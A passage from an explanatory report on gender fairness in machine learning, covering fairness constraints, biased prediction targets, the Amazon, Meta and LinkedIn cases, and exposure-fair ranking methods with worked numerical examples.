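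Reaching near equality lowered overall accuracy only slightly, from 86.0 to 84.5 percent. But the gap among high earners narrowed almost entirely because the model identified 222 fewer high-earning men. It identified only two more high-earning women. If a lender relied on these predictions, the result for high earners would be close to levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off while nobody gains. Another 193 women with lower incomes would receive a favourable prediction. The remaining difference of 1.1 points among high earners wasn't statistically significant, but the test data included only 590 high-earning women, so the true difference could plausibly be as large as 5 points.

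A fairness term can also lead a model to use gender explicitly. In an artificial example from the same paper, a model trained for accuracy gave one gender a positive weight. After adversarial training for demographic parity, that weight was negative, which cancelled what another feature revealed about gender. An employer who can't lawfully use gender would have to keep it out of the model's inputs.

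Adversarial training is also difficult to do reliably. Zhang and colleagues call it "hard to get right and often touchy", and their model drifted towards demographic parity until they increased α gradually during training. Their proof that the method reaches the chosen criterion assumes that training converges, and it relies on other conditions that they concede most neural networks don't meet. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, report that existing adversarial methods remove only part of the bias, and that a separately trained model can generally still recover the protected information. They got better and more stable results by using several adversaries that had to rely on different clues.

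### Minimising the worst group's loss

Engineers can also replace the average loss with the loss of whichever group fares worse:

minimise max(R_w, R_m)

where R_w and R_m are the average losses for women and men. Rejecting everyone with a career gap scores 45 percent, the error rate for women, while accepting everyone scores 35 percent and wins. Making the better-off group worse off never improves this objective, whereas it can improve one that penalises disparity. On the other hand, equal error rates don't guarantee equal true positive rates, so a system can do well on this objective and still reject more of the qualified women.

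Many services don't record gender. For them, *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) proposes minimising the highest average loss that reweighting the users could produce, within a limit on how uneven the weights may be. To protect every group that makes up at least a share α of the users, the limit has to be (1/α − 1)² on the paper's scale, which is 16 for a group of 20 percent.

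A limit that loose makes the method useless for the career-gap example. A reweighting can put all the weight on the applicants the system misjudges, who number 310 under the first rule and 350 under the second. The worst-case error rate is then 100 percent for both rules, so the objective can't separate them. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is tighter when losses vary much more between groups than within them. This may be true of a speech recogniser that fails on one accent, but it is unlikely to be true of hiring errors among women and men.

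"Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization" focuses on how a system changes over time. People whom a service treats badly tend to leave, so it has less data on people like them, and the next version serves them worse. The paper simulates two groups that start with equal numbers and similar accuracy. After 500 rounds of ordinary training, almost no data came from one of the groups. The worst-case objective prevented this, and in an experiment with a text autocomplete tool it made minority users more satisfied.

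### Using different thresholds for women and men

Hardt and colleagues adjust a trained model's decisions without changing the model. In the career-gap example, an accurate gender-blind score would be 0.71 for people without a career gap and 0.40 for people with one. Thresholds of 0.5 for men and 0.35 for women reproduce the earlier gender-aware rule, which rejects only men with career gaps and has an error rate of 0.29. The rule's true positive rate is slightly higher for women.

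To satisfy equal opportunity exactly, the employer could randomly reject one in twelve women with career gaps. The error rate would then be 0.292, still far below the gender-blind employer's 0.35 at zero disparity. But these random rejections would help only an employer who has to report equal rates for men and women.

This method requires each applicant's gender at the time of the decision, which is a serious obstacle in US hiring. *Goal Orientation for Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, by Xu and Zhang, points out that the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to alter the results of employment tests on the basis of sex.

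Hardt and colleagues argue that their criteria also improve incentives, because they shift the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker. Under an accuracy objective, the gender-blind employer rejects qualified women because a career gap is a crude feature. Under equal opportunity, it hires more unqualified people instead, which gives it a reason to find out why each applicant took time off.

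### Choosing among equally accurate models

The career-gap example has only one feature, so making the classifier fairer must lower its accuracy unless the employer uses gender. With more features, several models may be equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. Suppose applicants can also submit a work sample, and 200 of them do badly on it, although 80 of those 200 are qualified. Rejecting those 200 people produces 310 mistakes, as many as rejecting everyone with a career gap. If 64 of the 80 are men and 16 are women, the true positive rate is 88 percent for both groups. The career-gap rule produces a disparity of 42 points, but the two rules score equally on an accuracy objective.

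Fairness can therefore enter the objective as a tie-breaker:

minimise disparity subject to error ≤ lowest achievable error + ε

With ε = 0, the employer gives up no accuracy. A small allowance can help when there isn't an exact tie. With the career-gap feature alone, an ε of 0.01 lets the employer accept a quarter of the people with career gaps, which reduces the disparity from 42 to 32 points.

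Xu and Zhang explain that a firm in the United States may be liable if another selection process would produce less disparity and still serve its legitimate business needs. Lawyers call such a process a less discriminatory alternative. An employer can look for one by training many models with different features, settings and random starting points, then comparing the disparities of the most accurate ones.

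The best of 100 models will look good partly by luck, because each model's disparity is measured with error. If the test data contain 130 qualified women and 520 qualified men, and a model accepts 88 percent of each group, the measured disparity has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The chosen model's disparity is therefore likely to be larger among new applicants. A second set of test data, not used to choose the model, gives a more accurate estimate. A search that finds no better model also doesn't prove that none exists, since no search can try every model.

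### What the methods cost in tests

Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with three others on several datasets. Gender was the protected attribute in two of them, the census income data, with 48,842 people, and a Dutch census, with 60,420 people, where the task was to predict who held a prestigious occupation. They trained on three quarters of each dataset and tested on the rest.

Error rates varied much less than disparities, so most methods could remove a large part of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. The Dutch data were an exception, with the largest relative increase in errors. The reductions approach matched or beat the other methods, within statistical uncertainty. Adjusting thresholds after training brought disparities close to zero but sometimes produced more errors, and reweighting the data beforehand often left a substantial disparity. However, to keep the comparison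 even, the researchers gave every method the protected attribute as a feature. The results therefore don't show how well the reductions approach works when a system can't use gender, even though the ability to work without it is one of the approach's main advantages.

A classifier that meets a fairness limit on its training data may exceed it on new people. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the excess disparity on new data shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training examples in each group. The guarantee is therefore weakest for small groups, which are often the ones that need it. In the career-gap example, the allowance for excess disparity would be about twice as large for the 130 qualified women as for the 520 qualified men.

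Newer comparisons disagree about whether it is best to intervene before, during or after training. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), an overview, describes methods that act during training as the most efficient, because they optimise accuracy and fairness together. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) supports this view, reporting that two such methods, including the reductions approach, had better trade-offs than the data-cleaning method the paper itself proposes. But in *Where to Intervene?* (2026), which tested classifiers trained on artificial data designed to protect privacy, methods that act during training made only modest improvements, and methods that act before or after training corrected more. Of the methods that act during training, only the reductions approach consistently reduced unfairness.

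These results can be reconciled, because a method can remove little disparity and still lose very little accuracy relative to the amount it removes. Such a method is better suited to someone who needs to preserve accuracy than to someone who needs a large correction. The artificial data may also have contributed to the difference in results.

Combining fairness methods applied during and after training doesn't seem to help much. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) trained models with a fairness term until they reached a set level of disparity, then adjusted their outputs. On two datasets, the results generally fell between those of the two methods used separately.

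### Which women benefit?

All of these criteria compare averages, so a system can satisfy them and still treat some women much worse than others. In *Social Norm Bias*, Cheng, Mackey and colleagues (2021) looked for this in the *Bias in Bios* data. They deleted the pronouns, balanced women and men within each occupation, and trained a model to estimate how likely each biography was to have used "she". They then checked whether, among women in the same occupation, those with more typically feminine biographies received lower scores for their own job.

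In male-dominated occupations they often did. The University of Texas at Austin's *Algorithms That Adjust for Worker Race, Gender Still Show Biases* gives the example of "empowerment", which the algorithm associated with women. Female surgeons who used the word were less likely to be identified as surgeons.

The researchers call this social norm bias. They measured it as the correlation, across occupations, between the share of women and the advantage of writing in a feminine style. The table shows their results for classifiers that used averaged word embeddings.

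| Method | Accuracy | Typical gender gap in true positive rates | Norm bias | Norm bias, excluding job-relevant words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting the data | 94% | 6.1 points | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| A separate classifier for each gender | 94% | 6.0 points | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Thresholds for each gender | 97% | 0 points | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Reductions approach | 88% | 3.5 points | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| Adversary | 97% | 15 points | 0.55 | 0.13 |

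Separate thresholds eliminated the gender gap but left the norm bias the same as with no correction. Lowering the threshold for female surgeons doesn't change how the classifier ranks them, so the next women to be recognised are those who were just below the old threshold, and their biographies tend to be the ones that read most like men's. The adversary produced the lowest norm bias but the largest gender gap. An engineer who compared the methods only by gender gap would choose separate thresholds, which had the most norm bias.

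The accuracy figures make all five methods look better than they are, because each figure averages yes-or-no answers across 28 occupations. A classifier that always answered "no" would be right about 96 percent of the time, so the reductions approach's 88 percent is poor.

Some norm bias may also be harmless. "Computer" leans masculine in these data, but a classifier can reasonably use it to recognise software engineers. The last column of the table therefore uses only words with no particular link to the occupation. With only these words, most of the norm bias in the thresholds row remains, but little remains for the reductions approach or the adversary. Cheng and colleagues also tested BERT, a more capable language model. Its norm bias was about 0.46 with every method, and close to zero once they excluded job-relevant words. So the evidence that women lose out because of irrelevant features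 of their writing is strongest for simple classifiers with separate thresholds.

### When a person makes the final decision

Gender-blind constraints can distort the order within each group too, but in the opposite direction. Xu and Zhang show that if a system can't see group membership and has to meet a target for the ratio of selection rates, the best it can do is rank applicants by:

expected quality + λ · probability of belonging to the disadvantaged group

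Both terms are estimated from the applicant's file, so applicants gain by resembling the disadvantaged group, whether or not they belong to it. The career-gap example has a similar problem. When the gender-blind employer starts accepting people with career gaps, 80 of the 120 unqualified people who get in are men, and they benefit only because their files look like women's.

Xu and Zhang argue that part of this problem comes from misdescribing the task. Most fairness methods assume that the system's decision is final, but employers often use scores to choose whom to interview. If the interviewer will reject most bad candidates, interviewing a risky candidate wastes little more than the interviewer's time. The formula should then consider only similar applicants who would pass the interview, and use their expected quality and their probability of belonging to the disadvantaged group.

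Their example compares two applicants. Alice's future performance will probably be close to 5 on some scale, while Bob's has an equal chance of being close to 3 or close to 6. Alice's average is 5 and Bob's is 4.5, so a system that makes final decisions should prefer Alice. But if an interview then screens out anyone below 4.5, Bob is the better person to interview, because his average among the outcomes that pass is 6.1, while Alice's is 5.5.

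In simulations with a fairness target, systems that made the final selection chose candidates whose quality was 17.7 percent lower, on average, than if the systems had been allowed to see group membership. For systems designed to screen candidates for interview, the loss was 1.8 percent. Another test used records of 7,890 employees at a large company and required equal selection rates. To reach 90 percent of the best possible quality, a system with the usual objective had to send 27 percent of candidates to interview, compared with 24 percent for one with the screening objective.

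Both tests used racial groups, so the size of the effect for women is unknown. The company test also assumed that interviews always picked the best candidates and met the fairness target. Real interviewers may be biased against women, and a system that relies on them to correct its risky choices would then pass their bias on to the final decision.

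## What goes wrong when the prediction target is a poor substitute for the real goal?

The fairness methods in the previous section all rely on recorded outcomes, so they can fail when the record underrates women.

### How teams settle on a target

A model meant to identify good employees is usually trained to predict whom a company hired, whom it promoted or how its managers rated people. All three outcomes reflect somebody's judgement, but they supply very different amounts of data. A large employer might have hiring decisions for 100,000 past applicants but ratings for only the few thousand who joined, and promotions may take years. Hiring decisions are the most plentiful of the three but also the furthest from the goal, because each is a recruiter's guess about someone who has not yet worked for the company.

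An employer can try to avoid relying on opinions by predicting a measurable outcome. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes an employer who wants personable sales staff but can't measure that quality, so it selects the applicants with the highest predicted sales. But sales depend partly on the employer. If managers give the largest accounts to men, men will sell more, and a model trained on those results will predict higher sales for men. Advertising systems have a similar problem when they predict clicks.

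Teams often arrive at a target gradually, rather than through one deliberate choice. To study this, one of the two researchers spent six months of 2017 working as a data scientist at an American e-commerce company. One of its subsidiaries sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan, and its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The staff agreed that a good lead was someone a dealer would finance, which made dealers' past decisions the obvious target. But few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores. Market research and word of mouth suggested that dealers were much more likely to approve people with scores above 500, so the team defined a good lead as someone with a score above 500.

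That didn't work either. The company had scores, given as ranges, for only about 10 percent of its leads. Many people were in the 476 to 525 range, which straddles the threshold, and the models sorted them little better than chance. The company halted the project.

Each substitution was a sensible response to missing data, and the staff called the goal "quality" throughout. Passi and Barocas report that the staff did not explicitly debate the ethics of these choices, although the choices mattered to borrowers. A model of each dealer's decisions would have reproduced the dealers' preferences, including any prejudices, but would have given almost everyone a chance with some dealer. The 500 threshold might have led dealers to consider people they used to overlook, but it would have shut out everybody below it, including people dealers had financed before. The study concerns car loans and did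 not measure gender gaps, but a hiring team that lacks good performance data faces much the same pressure to use a substitute.

The choice of target can disadvantage women even when the records are accurate. Women may have less of what the target measures, such as years of unbroken service, or the available features may predict it less well for them, as in the career-gap example. An employer could even choose such a target to exclude women, which would be hard to prove if the target looked neutral. Inaccurate records cause a further problem. Engineers usually take the test data from the same source as the training data, and when both contain the same error, a model that repeats it appears accurate.

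### A perfect predictor of a biased record

Suppose a company tests its system on 100 men and 100 women. Fifty of each are capable. Managers had already rated 45 of the capable men and 30 of the capable women as good performers, and gave nobody else that rating. The system predicts these ratings perfectly.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Capable | 50 | 50 |
| Rated good by managers | 45 | 30 |
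| Accepted by the system | 45 | 30 |
| True positive rate, measured against the ratings | 100% | 100% |
| Share of capable people accepted | 90% | 60% |

The system makes no mistakes when measured against the ratings, so by that measure it satisfies both equal opportunity and equalised odds. But it misses 20 capable women and only 5 capable men.

To see why a fairness constraint can't repair this, write C = 1 for a capable person and Y = 1 for a person rated good. Since managers gave good ratings only to capable people, and the system accepts only people with good ratings, the share of capable women it accepts is:

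P(Ŷ = 1 | C = 1, A = w) = P(Y = 1 | C = 1, A = w) × P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = w)

For women this is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and for men it is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. An equal opportunity constraint acts only on the second factor, which is already equal for women and men. Managers set the first factor when they wrote their reviews. Because the measured disparity is zero, a penalty on it is also zero for any λ and doesn't help either.

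A system that did what the company wanted would look worse on these data, so an engineer comparing the two systems would discard it. If it accepted all 100 capable people, its decisions would differ from the ratings in 25 cases, an apparent error rate of 12.5 percent. It would also fail equalised odds, because it would appear to have wrongly accepted 20 of the 70 women without a good rating (29 percent) but only 5 of the 55 men without one (9 percent).

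Demographic parity does show a gap, because the system accepts 45 men and 30 women. The system could close it by accepting 15 more women or by rejecting 15 of the men. Either change adds 15 mistakes against the ratings, so the objective gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Rejecting the men is levelling down, because it lowers the share of capable men accepted to the women's 60 percent. Accepting 15 more women at random from the 70 without a good rating would add only about 4 capable women, because only 20 of the 70 are capable and a perfect predictor of the ratings gives them all the same score. Equal selection rates are appropriate here only because the example assumes equal numbers of capable men and women, which the company could not have learned from its ratings.

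### How much error can a fairness test tolerate?

An auditor may suspect that managers underrated some people but not know which ones. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) proposes a sensitivity analysis for this situation. The auditor sets a limit, δ, on the share of people whose recorded outcome is wrong. Software then finds the smallest and largest true values of the fairness measure that are consistent with the data and this limit. The method needs only each person's gender, recorded outcome and prediction.

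A simple version of this calculation can be done by hand for the 200 employees. Suppose δ is 5 percent, so up to 10 ratings are wrong, and the auditor is confident that managers sometimes overlooked capable people but never overrated anyone. If all 10 overlooked people are women, the system accepted 30 of 40 capable women (75 percent) and every capable man. If all 10 are men, it accepted 45 of 55 capable men (82 percent) and every capable woman. The true gap could therefore be as large as 25 points in men's favour or 18 points in women's, even though the measured gap is zero. At δ = 12.5 percent, which is how often the ratings are actually wrong, the possible gap runs from 45 points in men's favour to 36 in women's. The true gap is 30 points in men's favour, but the auditor can't tell from this range which group is worse off.

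Fawkes and colleagues examined 14 standard datasets for fairness research and judged that about two thirds used a flawed substitute for the real outcome as their target. They trained three kinds of classifier on the datasets to satisfy various fairness criteria, and found that small amounts of error could make the results uninformative. When they allowed for up to 5 percent wrong labels and up to 5 percent of the population missing from the census income data, the worst-case violation of equalised odds was the maximum possible.

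These are worst cases, which real errors are unlikely to match. An auditor who knows more about how the errors arose can narrow the range, but a mistaken assumption can make the narrower range falsely reassuring, so the researchers advise starting with as few assumptions as possible. Demographic parity was the most robust criterion they tested because it ignores recorded outcomes, so it also doesn't benefit when the records are good.

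### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known hiring case comes from Jeffrey Dastin's 2018 Reuters investigation, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, which relied on five people familiar with the project. A team at Amazon began building the tool in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Its models learned from résumés sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men.

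By 2015, Amazon had realised that the tool was not rating applicants for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Engineers edited the models to treat particular terms neutrally, but the models might still discriminate in other ways. In the *Bias in Bios* experiments, classifiers could still infer gender after researchers had deleted pronouns and names, which suggests that this was a realistic worry.

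Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. Besides showing gender bias, the tool had often recommended unqualified people, and Dastin's sources described its results as almost random.

Dastin's article about Amazon's recruiting tool does not specify which recorded outcome the models predicted, so it can't show how much of the bias came from the target and how much came from having few women's résumés. The case therefore doesn't prove that a model trained on past hiring decisions will copy them, though people often cite it as proof. The article also gives no error rates for women and men, and the effect on real applicants is unknown. According to Dastin's sources, recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

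### A wrong target in healthcare

The best-measured example of a wrong target comes from healthcare and concerns race, not gender. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined software that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs as a substitute for medical need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

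The scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking them against recorded costs would have revealed little wrong. The researchers found the problem because they also had data on patients' illnesses. They estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Employers seldom have a similarly independent measure of their staff's ability.

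### The lawsuit over Meta's layoffs

In July 2026, 26 employees sued Meta over layoffs that affected about 8,000 people. According to *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026), they allege that Meta scored and ranked staff with AI-assisted tools that drew on keystrokes, mouse activity, messages and how much each person used AI. They also allege that Meta did not pause this scoring for people on approved leave, which lowered their scores and made them more likely to lose their jobs. These allegations concern leave and disability, and no court has found gender bias.

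If that is what happened, a simple example shows the fault. Suppose two people each complete 100 units of work in every month they work, and one of them takes four months of leave. That person's monthly average over the year is 67, but dividing by months worked would give both people 100. Averaging over the whole year would hurt women more if they took more leave than men, but it would also penalise a father on parental leave. *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs include eight women who took maternity or pregnancy-related leave and four men who took parental leave. The suit includes claims under laws against sex and pregnancy discrimination, but the experiences of 26 people can't show how the layoffs affected women and men overall.

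Meta denies the allegations. One of its directors stated in a court declaration that business leaders, not AI, chose whom to lay off, and that nobody's leave or disability was a factor. The criteria she listed include job level, tenure, location and past performance ratings. The accuracy of those ratings could therefore be in question even if people made every decision.

On 17 July, Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs. He found that the case raised "serious questions" but that the workers had not shown they were likely to win. He also held that private arbitration could later compensate them for lost jobs and benefits. Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* (2026) highlights his remark that the workers "were not in the rooms where it happened". People who are not present for such decisions have little chance of learning what a system was built to predict,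 or whether anyone used its scores.

Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, reports that on 24 August Judge Orrick said he was unlikely to grant a preliminary injunction to preserve the workers' jobs and benefits during the case. He thought the claims were probably better suited to arbitration, where the workers can seek an independent audit of the layoff decisions.

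### Choosing and checking a target

Engineers can check for a bad target before training a model. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which engineers imagine a model that predicts the proposed target perfectly and ask what would still be wrong. A perfect model of past hiring decisions would repeat every recruiter's mistakes, and one of activity on company laptops would penalise anyone on leave.

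Teams can also compare candidate targets by building a model for each. *FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) is an interactive simulator that does this with real people's results on cognitive tests. The user defines a "good" employee twice, each time giving different weights to memory, processing speed, reasoning, attention and behavioural restraint. For each definition, the software computes everyone's weighted score, draws 100 "good" employees at random from the top 15 percent, and trains a model to recognise people like them. It then shows the proportions of women and men each model selects, along with their true and false positive rates.

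Gala and colleagues report that changing the target's definition often makes a major difference to who gets selected. However, their simulator is a teaching tool, and they leave testing with users and in real hiring to future work. Employers who use cognitive tests usually choose current employees they consider good, rather than setting weights directly, and prejudice can affect that choice. A smaller gender gap also doesn't prove that a target is better, since an employer could probably eliminate the gap by selecting people born in the first half of the year.

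Engineers need another measure of the real goal to check whether a target tracks it. Guerdan and colleagues describe training a model on one outcome and testing it on others that experts consider relevant. Suppose the 200 employees also complete a work sample, which assessors grade without knowing whose it is. Forty capable men and 40 capable women pass, and nobody else does. If passing is unrelated to how managers rated a capable person, the system trained on the ratings will have accepted about 36 of the 40 men who passed (90 percent) and 24 of the 40 women (60 percent), the same gap as among all capable employees. A fifth of the capable people fail the work sample, but it still reveals the bias because capable women and men fail equally often.

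A second measure with the same bias would be useless. If managers promoted only people they had rated highly, the system would have accepted every promoted man and woman, and the check would find no gap. Testing predictions against something that should be irrelevant can also help. If a model meant to predict performance predicts parental leave, its target may be measuring the wrong thing.

Once a company has two measures, it can combine them into a single target. The rule it uses affects the share of capable people who would count as good performers, as the table shows.

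| Who counts as a good performer | Capable men | Capable women |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone rated good by managers | 90% | 60% |
| Anyone who passes the work sample | 80% | 80% |
| Anyone who does either | 98% | 92% |
| Only people who do both | 72% | 48% |

If either measure is enough, more of the capable women and men count as good performers than with the ratings alone, and the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 6. Fewer than half of the capable women count when both measures are required, even though that rule looks more rigorous. Real tests also pass some people who aren't capable, and the "either" rule would count all of them as good performers.

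Gala and colleagues suggest combining the judgements of several managers, or measures such as time to promotion, length of service and sales. Averaging managers' opinions reduces the effect of any one manager's whims but leaves any prejudice they share. Latent class analysis, a statistical method that Guerdan and colleagues discuss, has the same problem. It estimates a hidden quality from the pattern of agreement among several measures, and it assumes that the measures' errors are unrelated once a person's true quality is taken into account. If five managers underrate the same woman because they share a prejudice, the method will treat their agreement as evidence that they are right.

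In the healthcare case, Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the software's manufacturer to test an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, instead of predicted cost alone. Their measure of racial bias, the number of extra chronic illnesses among Black patients compared with white patients who had the same score, fell by 84 percent.

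## Why can ranking by relevance give women less exposure, and what can replace it?

Engineers usually judge a ranked list of candidates by discounted cumulative gain, or DCG. Like the ranking objective in the first section, DCG is a weighted sum of the candidates' relevance, and it uses a fixed weight for each place:

DCG = rel₁/log₂(2) + rel₂/log₂(3) + … + relₙ/log₂(n + 1)

First place has a weight of 1, second place 0.63, third place 0.5 and sixth place 0.36. These weights also serve as estimates of exposure.

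Sorting by relevance maximises discounted cumulative gain (DCG). If a less relevant candidate is above a more relevant one, swapping them raises DCG by the difference in their relevance times the difference in the weights of their positions. Both differences are positive, so a swap can improve any list that isn't sorted by relevance.

### A small gap in relevance

*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) shows how ranking by relevance can affect six applicants for a software engineering job. A relevance of 0.82 means that 82 percent of the employers who run the search would find the applicant relevant.

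| Place | Applicant | Relevance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.36 |

The women's average relevance is 0.03 lower than the men's (0.78 versus 0.81), but their average exposure is 45 percent lower (0.39 versus 0.71). Singh and Joachims point out that bias among 3 percent of employers could account for the whole difference in relevance.

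This order barely affects DCG. Swapping the third man with the first woman would lower it by 0.01 × (0.50 − 0.43), or about 0.0007, from a total of 2.647, yet sorting software always puts him ahead of her.

The exposure figures depend on a conventional formula for how attention falls with position, and real attention may fall faster or slower. Attention also depends on more than position. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that unusual-looking results draw more attention than their position would predict. A company can estimate how much attention each position actually gets by experimenting with the order of its results.

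### When clicks become training data

The gap can grow if the system learns from clicks. Suppose the chance of a click is exposure times relevance, as in a simple model Singh and Joachims use. The first man then gets clicks from 82 percent of employers, and the first woman from 0.43 × 0.79, or 34 percent. If engineers treat click rates as relevance, average relevance appears to be 0.58 for the men and 0.31 for the women. That gap of 0.27 is nine times the real one. A model trained on these clicks will learn to score women like these lower in later searches.

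The same mistake can hide the problem from an auditor who compares exposure with relevance. Relative to these false relevance figures, the women already receive slightly more exposure than the men.

Engineers can correct for position by dividing each click rate by the corresponding exposure. For the first woman, 0.34/0.43 gives back 0.79. This works only if the exposure estimates are right, and it doesn't correct for any prejudice that affects whom employers click on.

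### What audits have found

*Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines* (2018) looked for a gender gap in candidate rankings on Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder, using searches for 35 job titles in 20 cities. The researchers estimated each candidate's gender and fitted 12 statistical models of rank that controlled for visible differences such as job title, education and experience. Six of the models compared only closely matched women and men. Men ranked higher in all 12 models, and the difference was statistically significant in 11.

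The gap was small, though. At around rank 50, a man appeared 0.4 to 2.4 places higher than a comparable woman. Some of the gap may reflect information that the sites had and the researchers didn't, and the results are now eight years old.

One dataset contains Google's top 100 image results for each of 96 occupations. *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2022) reports that in 41 of those occupations, more than 80 percent of the images showed the same gender. Some occupations really are that lopsided, so this doesn't prove that the ranking distorted anything. But sorting by relevance can exaggerate an imbalance, much as accuracy does in the blurred photographs of cooks. If 70 percent of people who search for "CEO" find pictures of men relevant and 30 percent find pictures of women relevant, every man's picture scores 0.7 and every woman's 0.3. The first page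 will then show only men. Singh and Joachims cite research showing that skewed image results affect people's beliefs about occupations.

Rankings of jobs can differ by gender too. *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems* describes an experiment on four Chinese job boards with fictitious applicants who differed only in gender. The jobs recommended only to the women had modestly lower wages and required less experience than those recommended only to the men. The wording differed much more, and the ads for the women's jobs had 0.58 standard deviations more stereotypically female content. The main cause was matching software that used the applicant's declared gender as an input.

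### The dispute over LinkedIn's feed

In late 2025, some women reported that their LinkedIn posts reached more people after they changed their profile gender to male. *OK, what's going on with LinkedIn's algo?* (Davis, 2025) describes their campaign, #WearthePants, which followed months of complaints about falling reach. LinkedIn had said in August that it was using large language models to help choose which posts to show.

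The Independent reports that two women with more than 154,000 followers between them posted the same content at the same time as two men with about 9,400, and that the men's posts had much higher reach. Megan Cornish said that her post views rose by 399 percent in the week she switched, but she had also used ChatGPT to rewrite her profile in more "agentic" language. Mathrubhumi reports that a reporter for the news agency AFP also saw a rise from the week before.

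In Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn's algorithm promote male profiles over female?*, LinkedIn's Sakshi Jain says the company's systems don't use gender to decide how visible a post is. She adds that LinkedIn tested a number of the posts and found that gender and pronouns had not influenced their distribution.

These reports provide little evidence for or against a gender gap in reach. Comparing one week with the next can't separate the effect of the profile change from the effects of different posts and of the attention that the experiment itself attracts. People whose reach stayed the same also have less reason to post about it. But LinkedIn's statement about inputs doesn't rule out a gap, because a system that doesn't receive gender can still respond to writing style. If Cornish's new wording caused the rise, the system's response to wording could itself disadvantage women who write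 differently. A better test would publish the same posts from many similar accounts and assign each account's gender at random. The results might not apply for long, since Social Media Today reports that LinkedIn has introduced a new feed-ranking system built on language models.

### Sharing exposure in proportion to relevance

One alternative to sorting is to let applicants take turns at the top. Singh and Joachims choose a probability Pᵢⱼ that applicant i appears in place j, and maximise the expected DCG:

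maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ · uᵢ · vⱼ

Here uᵢ is the applicant's relevance and vⱼ is the weight of the place. The probabilities for each applicant must add up to 1, and so must those for each place. To make exposure proportional to relevance, they add a condition:

(women's average exposure)/(women's average relevance) = (men's average exposure)/(men's average relevance)

The objective and all the conditions are linear in the probabilities, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently. The Birkhoff–von Neumann decomposition then converts the probabilities into a set of ordinary rankings and gives how often the site should use each one.

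For the six applicants, one optimal solution alternates women and men in the ranking, with a man first in 57 percent of searches and a woman first in 43 percent. Average exposure becomes 0.56 for men and 0.54 for women, and DCG falls by only 0.4 percent.

Singh and Joachims also consider giving women and men equal exposure whatever their relevance, which is a form of demographic parity. In this example, that too lowers DCG by about 0.4 percent, because the applicants are so similar in relevance. But if the women's relevance were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, equal exposure would lower DCG by 21 percent. Making exposure exactly proportional to relevance would then be impossible, because even the bottom three places would give the women more than their proportional share.

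Randomising equalises exposure only over many searches, so a single employer who is hiring still sees one group first. The list can also change when someone repeats a search, so Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity to keep it the same. The program also has N² unknowns for N candidates, or a million for a list of 1,000, which is a lot to solve during a live search.

Engineers can instead add an exposure term to the ranking model's training objective, much like the penalties for classifiers. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) finds that methods that act during training usually lose less accuracy than re-ranking the results afterwards.

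### Minimum shares in every top k

A simpler approach keeps a single list but requires enough women near the top. If women should make up a share p of the results, the number of women in the first k places must satisfy:

⌊p · k⌋ ≤ women in the top k ≤ ⌈p · k⌉

The brackets round down on the left and up on the right, and the rule applies at every k. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems with Application to LinkedIn Talent Search* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) proposes several algorithms for applying this rule. LinkedIn deployed one called DetGreedy, which fills the list from the top. If a gender is about to fall below its minimum, DetGreedy adds that gender's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it adds the highest-scoring remaining candidate among the genders that have not reached their maximum.

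With the six applicants and p = 0.5, neither gender has a minimum at first place, so the top man is ranked first. The top two must include a woman, so the top woman comes second. The same happens at places three and four and at five and six, so the list alternates, with a man first in each pair.

| Rule | Men's average exposure | Women's average exposure | DCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | 0.71 | 0.39 | 2.647 |
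| Minimum shares in every top k | 0.63 | 0.47 | 2.643 |
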